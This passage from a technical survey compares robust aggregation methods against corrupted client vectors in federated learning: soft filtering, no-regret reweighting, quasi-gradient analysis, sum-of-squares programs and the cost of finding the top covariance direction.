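The server must therefore prune the most distant vectors first. The clean vectors' average squared distance from their mean is their total variance, which is at most dσ². At most a fraction ε of them can lie farther away than r = σ√(d/ε), since otherwise the average would be higher. A ball of radius r around their mean thus contains nearly all the clean vectors. The ball's location is unknown, but the server can find a vector with more than half of all the vectors within 2r of it, and keep everything within 4r of that vector. Any vector inside the ball qualifies, and whichever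 qualifying vector the server finds, the kept region contains the whole ball.

This pruning is crude. For 320,000 equally variable dimensions and ε = 0.1, r is about 1,800σ, whereas a typical clean vector is only 566σ from the mean. But it limits the scores to the order of dσ²/ε. With D₁ of order ε, the number of rounds is of order

(dσ²/ε)·ε/σ² = d.

The corruption rate cancels, and so does the number of vectors.

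The theorem of Hopkins and colleagues gives a number of rounds of the same order. They bound D₁ by 5ε and run the loop for 10ερ/σ² rounds. They set ρ to 16dσ²/ε, the squared radius of the ball containing the vectors left after pruning, which gives 160d rounds. But two points in a ball can be two radii apart, so ρ must be four times as large to be a guaranteed ceiling, which raises the number of rounds to 640d. With this higher ceiling and ε = 0.1, the sharper count above gives about 30d rounds, if we ignore the clean vectors that pruning removes. That is still 30,000 rounds for vectors of 1,000 coordinates and nearly ten million for vectors of 320,000.

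The number of rounds depends on the dimension d only because dσ² is the largest possible total variance. If the server is given the total variance and prunes accordingly, the number of rounds is of the order of the effective rank instead, which helps when that rank is low.

Their theorem bounds the top eigenvalue by 60σ² for corruption rates up to 10%, but the proof has a gap near the upper end of that range. The proof bounds the squared distance between the two means by 12.5σ² + λ/3. At ε = 0.1, however, the lemma they cite gives λ a coefficient of at least 0.65 rather than 1/3, and the argument then yields no finite bound. Replacing that lemma with the overlap bound closes the gap, reduces the constant from 60 to about 5, and lowers the bias bound from 3.1σ to 1.2σ.

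### Outliers without an adversary

Hopkins and colleagues also use the rule on uncorrupted data. If the distribution has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, an ordinary average is occasionally far off. Their method divides the samples into groups, averages each group and runs the reweighting on the group averages. The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

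This works because, along every direction, most of the group averages lie close to the true mean, though a few may be far away. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a point with this property is essentially equivalent to a centre around which some capped weighting has small variance. Reweighting can therefore find such a point, with the same error, up to constants, as an average of Gaussian samples.

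### Filtering and the no-regret rule compared

| | Soft filter | No-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss in one round | All of a vector's weight | Half of a vector's weight |
| After the update | Rescale | Rescale and clip at the cap |
| Weight lost by a clean vector | Permanent, apart from rescaling | Recoverable |
| What the server must know | σ² and a rough ε | σ², ε and a ceiling on the scores |
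| Pruning beforehand | Not needed | Needed |
| Limit on the number of rounds | 2εn | Order d |

The rows on rounds show that the rule with the lower limit depends on the setting. With 100 clients and a corruption rate of 10%, the filter needs at most 20 rounds, whatever the dimension. But the proofs for random draws from a distribution with bounded variance require at least d·log(d)/ε vectors, which raises the filter's limit to at least 2d·log d. The no-regret rule's limit grows more slowly, in proportion to d, but its constant of 30 can cancel that advantage. For 1,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the proofs need about 69,000 vectors, and the limits are roughly 14,000 rounds for the filter and 30,000 for the no-regret rule.

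Code that runs both rules in the same loop has to allow for this difference. The pseudocode of Choudhary and colleagues gives the no-regret rule the filter's limit of 2εn rounds, which can be far too few. It also multiplies two step sizes, ε/(2dσ²) and half the inverse square of the largest distance between two vectors. Either would be reasonable alone, but their product depends on the units of measurement. With 1,000 coordinates, ε = 0.2 and σ² = 1, no vector can lose more than 0.005% of its weight in a round. With σ² = 10⁻⁵, the value in their experiments, the formula can subtract five times a vector's weight and leave it negative, so they presumably ran different code.

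### One analysis for both rules

Working independently in the same year, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) showed in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* that both rules succeed because they are descent methods for the same problem, which is to find the weighting q, under the cap, with the smallest top eigenvalue. The rules make the same multiplicative update but differ in the step size and in the set onto which they project. The no-regret rule projects onto the capped weightings, while the filter projects onto all weightings that sum to one, which in Kullback–Leibler divergence just means rescaling the weights.

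The problem isn't convex, so a descent method could in principle get stuck at a bad weighting. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt rule this out with a property of the outlier scores. Take any two capped weightings p and q, and compute the scores from the mean and top direction of q. If q's average score is no higher than p's, then q's top eigenvalue is at most a constant C times p's:

Σᵢ qᵢτᵢ ≤ Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ implies λ(q) ≤ C·λ(p)

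A vector of scores with this property is called a *generalised quasi-gradient*. An ordinary quasi-gradient has C = 1, which is possible only if the problem has no false minima.

The proof for mean estimation is short. Let a = √λ(p), b = √λ(q) and κ = ε/(1 − 2ε). The left-hand average is b². The right-hand average is at most a² plus the squared distance between the two means, which the overlap bound limits to κ(a + b)². So

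b² − a² ≤ κ(a + b)².

Dividing by a + b gives b − a ≤ κ(a + b), and therefore

b ≤ a·(1 + κ)/(1 − κ) = a·(1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε).

The constant C is the square of the last fraction, so it is 1.65 at a corruption rate of 10%, 4 at 20% and 49 at 30%. It becomes infinite at a corruption rate of one third, the same limit that Oliveira and colleagues find for simple reweighting methods. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt construct data for which a descent method can stop at exactly this ratio, so a better analysis cannot lower the ratio for methods that may start from any weights.

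The server can't check the condition because it doesn't know the clean weighting p, but it can check the top eigenvalue. Both rules are certain to reach a weighting that satisfies an approximate form of the condition, in which q's average score may be up to 1 + α times p's. For the no-regret rule with η = 1/(2ρ), α is 1/2, and smaller steps bring α closer to zero. For the filter, the clean vectors lose less weight than the corrupted ones until the clean vectors account for half of the total score. At that point, q's average score is at most 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times p's, so α is 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.25 at a corruption rate of 10%.

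These factors determine the lowest threshold the server can set and still be sure that every failed check leads to progress. The filter's column comes from the formula derived earlier, and the other two columns come from combining the regret bound with the overlap bound.

| Corruption rate | Soft filter | No-regret, η = 1/(2ρ) | No-regret, very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2σ² | 2.0σ² | 1.2σ² |
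| 10% | 2.5σ² | 2.9σ² | 1.65σ² |
| 20% | 3.6σ² | 10.5σ² | 4.0σ² |
| 30% | 6.1σ² | none | 49σ² |

With η = 1/(2ρ), a threshold of 9σ² is safe for corruption rates up to 19%, and no threshold is safe above 2/7 (about 29%). Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt give looser thresholds for the no-regret rule, such as 11σ² at a corruption rate of 10% with very small steps.

Filtering is safer at high corruption rates because its guarantee covers any rate below one half. That guarantee requires equal starting weights. With other starting weights, the filter can fail even at much lower rates. The no-regret guarantee holds for any starting weights that give every clean vector some weight, since multiplying a zero weight leaves it at zero. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt expect that a better analysis would also extend the no-regret guarantee to one half when the weights start equal. Hopkins and colleagues prove the guarantee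 up to one half only for a soft filter that measures its scores from the median.

As the corruption rate ε approaches zero, the no-regret rule's lowest safe threshold approaches σ², while the filter's never goes below 2σ². The lower threshold is an advantage for Gaussian-like data with a known variance of 1, where the sharper guarantee needs a threshold just above 1.

In the earlier example of 9,900 Gaussian vectors and 100 corrupted ones, with a variance of 1.48, the soft filter would take more weight from the clean vectors than from the corrupted ones. The no-regret rule is guaranteed to make progress if the overall average score is more than 1 + α times the average clean score. The average clean score is about 1.00, so any step size with α below 0.47 makes progress. The standard step, with α = 1/2, is slightly too large to guarantee it.

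Hopkins and colleagues therefore replace η = 1/(2ρ) with ε/ρ for such data. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt subtract 1 from every score, which increases the weight of vectors less than one clean standard deviation from the mean. Neither version needs the tail tests that filters use for Gaussian-like data, but both take on the order of d/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 coordinates and ε = 0.01, d/ε² is ten million.

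Quasi-gradients also work for problems where ordinary gradients fail. In robust linear regression, a descent method can stop at a point arbitrarily far from the best solution, even when ε is tiny. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt find scores that still have the quasi-gradient property for this problem. Under assumptions about the noise and the fourth moments of the data, a filter based on these scores reduces the excess prediction error to order ε, compared with order √ε for the best earlier efficient method.

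### Plain gradient descent on the weights

Gradient descent can replace the multiplicative update. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) minimise the top eigenvalue by moving the weights a small step against its gradient, then projecting them back under the cap, this time in Euclidean distance.

For a fixed top direction v, the gradient with respect to weight i is

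(v·yᵢ)² − 2(v·μ)(v·yᵢ) = τᵢ − (v·μ)².

The last term is the same for all the vectors, and the projection cancels it, since it adds or subtracts a common amount to make the weights sum to one. As Hopkins and colleagues point out, the method therefore produces the same weights as the simpler rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ητᵢ

followed by the projection. A vector's loss no longer depends on how much weight it has left, so a weight can reach zero. It can also return from zero, because the projection adds the common amount to every vector before it clips.

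When the weights start equal, the first step is almost the same as the multiplicative one. In the running example, if the step size halves the weights of the vectors at 20 before the projection, the mean falls to 1.00 and the variance to 15.3, compared with 0.99 and 14.9 for the multiplicative step.

Cheng and colleagues' main result is that any weighting at which the method nearly stops changing the weights gives a nearly optimal estimate of the mean, so the starting weights don't need to be specially chosen. They prove this for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and say the argument adapts to data with bounded variance. They think it plausible that gradient descent would be more stable than the earlier algorithms, some of which depend on carefully tuned parameters.

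The proven number of rounds is very large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Cheng and colleagues give n²d⁴ for the top eigenvalue and nd³/ε for a smoothed version. The regret argument of Hopkins and colleagues reduces the number of rounds to nd²/ε². For 10,000 vectors with 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10¹⁶, 10¹¹ and 10¹⁰ rounds, compared with a few thousand for the multiplicative rule.

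Much of the remaining difference comes from how the proofs measure distance. The regret of gradient descent depends on the Euclidean length of the whole list of scores, which can be √n times the largest score, while the multiplicative rule's regret depends only on the largest score. Hopkins and colleagues also allow for a distance of up to √2 between two weightings, but the cap limits this distance to √(2ε/n)/(1 − ε). Using this limit in their argument removes the factor n and leaves a bound of order d²/ε, which would be about 100,000 rounds in the same example, before constants.

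## Sum-of-squares: finding the weights with one convex program

Filtering and the no-regret rule improve the weights step by step. The sum-of-squares rule solves a single convex program instead, which replaces a search that would find good weights but take far too long. Kothari and Steurer (2017, *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*) and Hopkins and Li (2017, *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*) developed the rule independently. It needs far more computation than the other two rules, but for some kinds of data its bias is well below √ε·σ.

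### The exhaustive search

With unlimited computation, a server could check every subset of (1−ε)n received vectors and stop at the first whose variance is at most ξ in every direction. Such a subset always exists because the uncorrupted vectors form one, and the overlap bound applies to any subset that passes.

In the running example, the server keeps 90 of the 100 vectors:

| Vectors dropped | Variance | Mean | Passes at a threshold of 9 |
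|---|---|---|---|
| All ten corrupted | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| The five at 20 and five clean at −1 | 6.1 | 0.61 | Yes |
| The five at 20 and five clean at +1 | 6.3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The five at 10 and five clean at −1 | 21.8 | 1.17 | No |

Many other subsets pass, including some that keep one of the vectors at 20, but none has a mean below 0 or above 0.61, so the server can use the first one it finds. The problem is that there are about 17 trillion subsets for 100 vectors and about 10¹⁴⁰ for 1,000.

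### The search as a system of polynomials

Kothari and Steurer write the search as a list of polynomial constraints. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the original vectors and y₁, …, yₙ the received ones. The unknowns are a number wᵢ and a vector x′ᵢ for each i, and μ′ is the mean of the x′ᵢ. For data with bounded variance, the constraints are:

1. wᵢ² = wᵢ for every i
2. Σᵢ wᵢ = (1−ε)n
3. wᵢ(yᵢ − x′ᵢ) = 0 for every i
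4. (1/n) Σᵢ (v·(x′ᵢ − μ′))² ≤ ξ for every unit vector v

The first equation requires each wᵢ to be 1 or 0, which marks vector i as kept or dropped. The second sets the number of kept vectors. The third forces x′ᵢ to equal yᵢ if the server keeps vector i and leaves x′ᵢ free otherwise. A solution is a repaired dataset of n vectors, in which the server has replaced up to εn of the received vectors with vectors of its choice. The original vectors are always a solution.

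The replacements can be wrong. In the running example, the server could keep the 90 clean vectors and put all ten replacements at 9, for a variance of 8.2 and a mean of 0.9. The bias bound must also cover such solutions.

The fourth constraint covers infinitely many directions, but one matrix equation can replace it:

ξI − C′ = BBᵀ

Here C′ is the covariance matrix of the repaired vectors, I is the identity matrix and B is a d × d matrix of further unknowns. Multiplying by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives ξ − vᵀC′v = ‖Bᵀv‖², which can't be negative, so the variance along v is at most ξ. B is therefore a proof that the variance is small in every direction, and the server searches for B and the repaired vectors together.

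Rewriting the search doesn't make it easier. As Hopkins and Li note, solving systems of low-degree polynomial equations is NP-hard in general.

### Proofs that use only squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative. This gives a simple way to prove inequalities. For example, a² + b² ≥ 2ab because the difference is (a − b)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality has a proof of the same kind, which in two dimensions is

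(a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²) − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² = (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)².

A *sum-of-squares proof* can also use constraints. It writes the polynomial that should be non-negative as a sum of squares, plus sums of squares multiplied by polynomials that the constraints make non-negative, plus arbitrary polynomials multiplied by expressions that the constraints set to zero. To prove that wᵢ is at most 1, for instance, we can write

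1 − wᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)² + (wᵢ − wᵢ²),

where the last bracket is zero by the first constraint. The degree of a proof is the highest degree of any of its terms, which is 2 here.

### Pseudo-expectations

If the server had a probability distribution over solutions, it could return the average of μ′. Finding such a distribution is as hard as finding a solution, so the server settles for a *pseudo-expectation*. This is a rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial in the unknowns up to some degree ℓ, as if that number were the polynomial's average over solutions. It has to satisfy the following conditions:

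- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most ℓ/2.
- Ẽ gives zero to any polynomial multiple of an expression that the constraints set to zero, up to degree ℓ.

Averages over real distributions satisfy all of these conditions, but so do some pseudo-expectations that match no real distribution. Suppose the server must keep exactly one and a half of three vectors, so that wᵢ² = wᵢ and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.5. No solution exists, because each weight must be 0 or 1. But at degree 2, the values Ẽ[wᵢ] = 1/2 and Ẽ[wᵢwⱼ] = 1/8 for each pair meet every condition. At degree 4, no pseudo-expectation meets the conditions. Raising the degree rules out more pseudo-expectations that match no real distribution, and with no limit on the degree, it rules out all of them.

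The conditions on Ẽ are much easier to handle than the original constraints. The values Ẽ[ab] form a matrix with one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most ℓ/2, where a is the row's monomial and b the column's. Then Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every p exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the remaining conditions are linear equations in its entries. Finding such a matrix is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex program that standard methods solve in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. With N unknowns, the matrix has on the order of N^(ℓ/2) rows.

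### Carrying the proof over to the output

The server returns Ẽ[μ′], which may not be an average over real solutions. The bias bound still holds if there is a sum-of-squares proof of degree at most ℓ that every solution has a mean close to μ, the mean of the originals.

Kothari and Steurer's proof has this form. With only a bound on the variance, and with explicit constants for a threshold of 9σ², it goes as follows. Fix a direction u and let g = u·(μ − μ′) be the error of a solution along it. Let tᵢ be 0 if the adversary left vector i alone and the server kept it, and 1 otherwise. The adversary replaced at most εn vectors and the server dropped εn, so the tᵢ add up to at most 2εn. Wherever tᵢ is 0, x′ᵢ equals xᵢ, so only the other vectors contribute to the error:

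g = (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ · u·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

g² ≤ 2ε · (1/n) Σᵢ (u·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ))².

The average on the right equals g² plus the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)², where aᵢ = u·(xᵢ − μ) and bᵢ = u·(x′ᵢ − μ′) are the deviations of the original and repaired vectors from their own means. Another square limits this second part:

4a² + (4/3)b² − (a − b)² = (√3·a + b/√3)² ≥ 0

The average of aᵢ² is at most σ² and that of bᵢ² at most 9σ², so the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² is at most 4σ² + 12σ² = 16σ². Therefore

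g² ≤ 2ε(16σ² + g²), or g² ≤ 32εσ²/(1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.1 this is 4σ², so the mean of any solution is within 2σ of the clean mean.

Every step uses squares and has degree at most 4, so the conclusion also holds for a pseudo-expectation of degree 4, giving Ẽ[g²] ≤ 4σ². Since Ẽ[(g − Ẽ[g])²] can't be negative, (Ẽ[g])² is at most Ẽ[g²]. Ẽ[g] is the error of the server's output along u, so choosing u to point along that error shows that the bias is at most 2σ. The overlap bound gives the same limit for two weightings that differ by 2ε, so the relaxation adds computing time here but doesn't weaken the bound.

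A proof that checked every possible subset one by one would be just as valid, but it wouldn't help the server. Hopkins and Li point out that low-degree sum-of-squares proofs can almost never express arguments of that type.

The semidefinite program also has to be solved accurately enough for the proofs to hold. Hopkins and Li show that they still hold when the constraints are off by up to 2⁻ⁿ, because the proofs' coefficients are not too large. For 100 vectors, this error is about 10⁻³⁰, far below the 16-digit precision of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A larger error may well be harmless, but their analysis doesn't cover it.

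### How far the rule fits the loop

Choudhary and colleagues present the sum-of-squares rule as a third way to do the reweighting step of the common loop, and it fits the loop's stopping condition. If the received vectors pass the check, the loop returns their plain mean without building the program. Otherwise, the server solves the program and replaces each received vector yᵢ with Ẽ[x′ᵢ]. Averaging can't increase the variance, so the new vectors have variance at most 9σ² in every direction and pass the next check at k = 9.

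However, this method doesn't need the loop, because the program uses no top direction or outlier scores and leaves nothing for a second round to improve. A second round could even cause a problem, because the paper's pseudocode always uses 9σ² in the program but may use a threshold as low as √20·σ² in the loop. The new vectors can then fail the loop's check while already satisfying the program's constraints, so the program may return them unchanged until the loop reaches its limit of 2εn rounds.

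The program's values Ẽ[wᵢ] each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to (1−ε)n, so dividing them by (1−ε)n gives weights that respect the cap. Kothari and Steurer average the repaired vectors instead of using these weights. Hopkins and Li use no repaired vectors and define μ′ as the mean of the kept vectors, so their Ẽ[μ′] is essentially the weighted mean under these weights.

### A smaller bias from higher moments

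When only the variance is bounded, the sum-of-squares program gives a bias of order √ε·σ, which filtering also achieves with only a few dot products per vector. The program is worth considering when the clean vectors also have a bounded m-th moment for some even m above 2. The m-th moment is the average m-th power of their deviation along each direction.

The earlier argument for the variance carries over: corrupted vectors that move the mean by a distance a add at least ε·(a/ε)^m to the average m-th power. If that average can't exceed (Kσ)^m for some constant K, then

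a ≤ Kσ · ε^(1−1/m).

With m = 2 this is the familiar √ε. The proof replaces Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality, which also has a sum-of-squares version.

For Gaussian-like data, K grows like √m. Kothari and Steurer show that this factor is unavoidable by constructing two distributions that differ in a fraction ε of their mass and whose means differ by on the order of √m·ε^(1−1/m). The table gives the bias in units of σ for ε = 0.01, with other constants dropped.

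| Moment m | ε^(1−1/m) | √m · ε^(1−1/m) | Vectors needed for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 10³ |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 10⁶ |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10⁹ |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10¹² |

Most of the gain comes from the step to m = 4. The middle column reaches its minimum, of order ε√(log(1/ε)), when m is about 2·log(1/ε), which is 9 here. Hopkins and Li reach that order with d^O(log(1/ε)) vectors and a running time whose exponent is of order log²(1/ε). Kothari and Steurer state an exponent of only √(log(1/ε)) for a similar error on Gaussian data. This looks like a mistake, because ε^(−1/m) doesn't shrink to a constant until m is of order log(1/ε).

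The last column follows from the same effect that inflates the top eigenvalue of small samples. If the variance is σ² in every direction, a clean vector has length about √d·σ, so it alone adds about d^(m/2)σ^m/n to the m-th moment along its own direction. To keep this contribution bounded, n must be at least of order d^(m/2). With 100 clients and m = 4, that allows about ten dimensions of equal variance.

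Filtering reaches ε√(log(1/ε))·σ on Gaussian-like data with far fewer vectors, but only if the server knows the clean variance in every direction. Kothari and Steurer's program doesn't need the variance as an input. It limits the m-th moment of the repaired vectors relative to their own variance, so the server supplies only ε and a constant for how heavy the tails may be. The program also estimates the covariance matrix, with a relative error of order m·ε^(1−2/m) in every direction. The bias along each direction shrinks with the clean variance in that direction.

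These results cover only low corruption rates. The central lemma assumes ε < 0.01 and requires C·m·ε^(1−2/m) to stay below an unspecified constant, where C describes the tails. Kothari and Steurer give 10⁻¹⁰ as an example, which would require ε below 10⁻²¹ when C = 1 and m = 4. The real limit is surely much higher, but the proof does not cover a server that plans for 10% malicious clients. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) studies corruption rates close to the highest that any aggregator can tolerate.

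### Which data have a certificate

The largest variance over all directions is an eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly. For the fourth moment and above, finding the worst direction is NP-hard in general, so the server can't simply check whether a dataset satisfies the bound. It needs a certificate: the polynomial

(Kσ)^m‖v‖^m − average of (v·(x − μ))^m

must be a sum of squares in the coordinates of v. Researchers then say that the data have *certifiably bounded* moments. As with the matrix B, the program looks for the certificate along with the repaired vectors.

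Take vectors whose coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Expanding the fourth power gives

3‖v‖⁴ − average of (v·x)⁴ = 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴),

and each v⁴ is the square of v². So these vectors have a certificate for m = 4.

The early papers found certificates for Gaussians, for data with independent coordinates and for rotations of such data. Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer (2018) added distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a smooth function of the data can vary. Nobody knew whether certificates exist for all *sub-Gaussian* distributions, whose tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and many specialists suspected they don't. So until 2024, the best polynomial-time guarantee for general sub-Gaussian data was still √ε.

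Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) settled the question in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* by proving that every sub-Gaussian distribution has a certificate for every even m, with K equal to a universal constant times √m. The existing programs therefore reach a bias of order ε^(1−1/m) on all such data.

The proof shows that the squares exist without constructing them. If a polynomial isn't a sum of squares, some pseudo-expectation must give it a negative value, so it is enough to show that none does. This reduces to bounding the largest value among a family of linear functions of the data. By a theorem of Michel Talagrand, that value is at most a constant factor larger for sub-Gaussian data than for Gaussian data, which were already known to have certificates. The server doesn't need the proof to supply the squares because the solver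 finds them.

The theorem requires bounds on moments of very high order. Under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a widely used but unproven assumption in complexity theory, for any fixed order there are distributions whose moments look Gaussian up to that order but which have no certificate for m = 4. So finding that gradients have a modest fourth or even tenth moment would not establish that the program works on them.

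### Evidence that the cost is unavoidable

Without a limit on computing time, on the order of d/ε vectors are enough to estimate the mean of sub-Gaussian data with a bias close to ε. Efficient algorithms seem to need many more. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues cite a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages. Under this bound, reaching a bias of order ε^(1−1/m) requires d^Ω(m) vectors, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to m. The bound also applies to tests based on low-degree polynomials, and later work extends it to sum-of-squares programs.

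These results apply only to particular classes of algorithms, so a method outside them could still do better. But the classes include most of the known techniques, and the bound has the same form as the number of vectors the programs use. It would be surprising if an aggregator for arbitrary sub-Gaussian data improved on √ε with a number of vectors proportional to d.

### The size of the program

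Choudhary and colleagues left the rule out of their experiments because, they write, current solvers can't handle its degree-4 constraints in reasonable time above ten dimensions. They give no benchmark, but counting the unknowns makes the claim plausible. With 100 vectors in ten dimensions, the version for bounded variance has 100 weights wᵢ, 1,000 coordinates of repaired vectors and 100 entries of B. A degree-4 pseudo-expectation for these 1,200 unknowns needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree at most 2, or 721,801 rows. Storing half of this symmetric matrix would take about two terabytes, and the servers used for the experiments had 96 gigabytes of memory.

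The method can go beyond ten dimensions if the server drops the repaired vectors and keeps only the wᵢ as unknowns, as Hopkins and Li's definition of the mean allows. The main matrix for 100 vectors then has 5,051 rows whatever the dimension. A degree-4 proof much like the one above limits the bias, measured from the mean of the untouched vectors, to 1.5σ when ε = 0.1 and the threshold is 9σ². But even this smaller program has about four million distinct entries to determine, and the server would have to solve it in every round of training. Filtering already guarantees a bias of the same order.

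Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the better bias without solving the large program. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) speeds up existing programs without changing the standard algorithm. It also describes a separate line of work that studies how a sum-of-squares algorithm behaves on one specific problem, then uses eigenvectors to build a fast method that draws on the same higher-moment information. Hopkins and Li hoped for a practical algorithm of this kind for separating mixtures of Gaussians. Such a method would still need enough vectors for the higher moments to be meaningful, and with 100 clients and a large model, the shortage of vectors is as serious an obstacle as the solver.

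## Running the loop on vectors with millions of coordinates

Filtering and the no-regret rule need one quantity in each round that takes a lot of computation, the top direction. The textbook method starts by writing out the weighted covariance matrix, which has d² entries. The largest image classifier that Choudhary and colleagues trained has 1.7 million parameters, so its matrix would have 2.9 trillion entries and fill 23 terabytes in double precision. Researchers have mostly avoided this by cutting the vectors into pieces, which gives up the guarantee and was unnecessary with a hundred clients.

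### Three ways to find the top direction

An exact eigenvector computation on the full d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000. With cubic scaling, 1.7 million dimensions would take 23 years per round.

The second method works with an n × n matrix of inner products. Let Z be the matrix whose i-th row is √wᵢ·(yᵢ − μ). The weighted covariance is ZᵀZ, and the smaller matrix is ZZᵀ. If u is a unit eigenvector of ZZᵀ with eigenvalue λ, then

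ZᵀZ(Zᵀu) = Zᵀ(ZZᵀu) = λZᵀu,

so Zᵀu points along an eigenvector of the covariance with the same eigenvalue. The two matrices share all their non-zero eigenvalues, so the largest one gives the top direction. The server doesn't even have to compute that direction, because the entries of u already contain the outlier scores:

wᵢτᵢ = λuᵢ²

Each uᵢ² is vector i's share of the variance. In the running example, it is 14.5% for each of the five vectors at 20.

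Computing the inner products takes n²d operations, but the server does this only once. When the weights change, the mean changes too, but its inner products with the vectors are weighted sums of numbers the server already has. Each later round takes at most about n³ operations, which is a million for 100 clients.

The third method, power iteration, starts with a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with

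Σᵢ wᵢ (v·(yᵢ − μ)) (yᵢ − μ),

rescaled to length one. This sum equals the covariance matrix times v, but the server never writes the matrix out, so a step costs on the order of nd. Each step multiplies the part of v along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the top direction gradually dominates. Lee and colleagues put the cost of approximate methods at d²·log d, which is right for a matrix that is already written out but far too high when d is much larger than n.

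The table compares the three methods for d = 1.7 million, with rough times at the speed of that single core.

| Method | Order of cost | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance matrix | d³ | 5×10¹⁸ (23 years) | 5×10¹⁸ (23 years) |
| Inner products | n²d | 1.7×10¹⁰ (3 seconds) | 1.7×10¹⁴ (7 hours) |
| One step of power iteration | nd | 1.7×10⁸ (0.03 seconds) | 1.7×10¹⁰ (3 seconds) |

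The number of steps depends on how precise the direction has to be, and filtering doesn't need much precision. The proof that corrupted vectors lose more weight than clean ones works for any direction along which the variance is high enough, which at a corruption rate of 10% means above 2.5σ². According to a standard bound that Lee and colleagues cite, N steps in d dimensions find a direction whose variance is at least

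0.9λ / (1 + 4d·0.9^(2N)),

unless the random start is unlucky. For 1.7 million dimensions and 100 steps, this is just under 0.9λ. A server that stops when it measures a variance of 8σ² or less can therefore be confident that the top eigenvalue is at most about 9σ².

### Cutting the vectors into blocks

The implementations that researchers have tested on neural networks instead cut each vector into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, run the whole loop on each block separately and join the results. Each covariance matrix then has only a million entries.

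The guarantee now holds for each block but not for the whole vector. Errors in separate blocks combine like errors in separate coordinates, so c blocks with error b each give a total error of b·√c.

A model with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, so the factor is about 18. For 1.7 million parameters, the factor is 41. The number of blocks grows in proportion to d, so the factor grows as √d, as it does for the weak aggregators, but with a smaller constant.

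Choudhary and colleagues showed that an adversary can cause this loss in practice. They trained image classifiers with chunked versions of filtering and the no-regret rule, and an adversary who knew the thresholds produced an error that grew like √d and matched their formula almost exactly.

Chunking does worse than aggregating whole vectors, by an amount that depends on the number of vectors. With few vectors, the inflated eigenvalues of small samples spoil the guarantee even without chunking. The next table gives the bias that can pass the check. It assumes 320,000 equally variable coordinates, a corruption rate of 10% and a threshold of nine times the top eigenvalue of the clean sample, measured either on whole vectors or on one block.

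| Number of vectors | Whole vectors | 320 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58σ | 74σ |
| 10,000 | 6.7σ | 23σ |
| 320,000 | 2.0σ | 18σ |
| 32,000,000 | 1.1σ | 17σ |

With 100 clients, chunking reduces accuracy by less than a third under these assumptions. The loss reaches the full factor of 18 only when there are enough vectors for the strong guarantee to be meaningful.

A low effective rank r also limits the loss, provided each block has its own threshold. A block's clean variance can't exceed its total variance, and these totals add up to rσ² across all the blocks. The loss is therefore at most √r, even if there are many more blocks than r. But Choudhary and colleagues followed earlier work and used one constant threshold for every block, so their method tolerates as much corruption in a block whose clean coordinates hardly vary as in the noisiest block.

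Larger blocks reduce the loss but take longer. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a model of about 262,000 parameters, increasing the block size from 1,000 to 5,000 coordinates lowers √c from 16 to 7, but a training step with chunked filtering takes 263 seconds instead of about 35. Even small blocks can be slow. Choudhary and colleagues didn't run the no-regret rule on their largest model because training it once would have taken several days.

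With so few clients, chunking also takes more operations than using whole vectors. Eigenvector computations on blocks of m coordinates take about dm² operations in total, compared with n²d for the inner products of whole vectors. For m = 1,000 and n = 100, that is a hundred times as many per round. If memory is limited, the server can read the vectors block by block, because the inner product of two whole vectors is the sum of their inner products over the blocks. It adds up 320 matrices of size 100 × 100, finds one set of weights and applies it to every block. This gives the exact result for the whole vector, with no factor of √c.

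Another shortcut, the DnC defence, computes the top direction from a random subset of the coordinates and removes outliers in a single pass. Choudhary and colleagues don't count it as a strong aggregator because it never recomputes the direction, so it misses corrupted vectors that lie along a different one.

### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues argue that strong aggregation cannot avoid the time it takes to find the top direction. They use a reduction, describing a set of vectors for which anyone with a fast strong aggregator could find the top direction quickly. If finding the top direction of such sets is slow, strong aggregation must be slow too.

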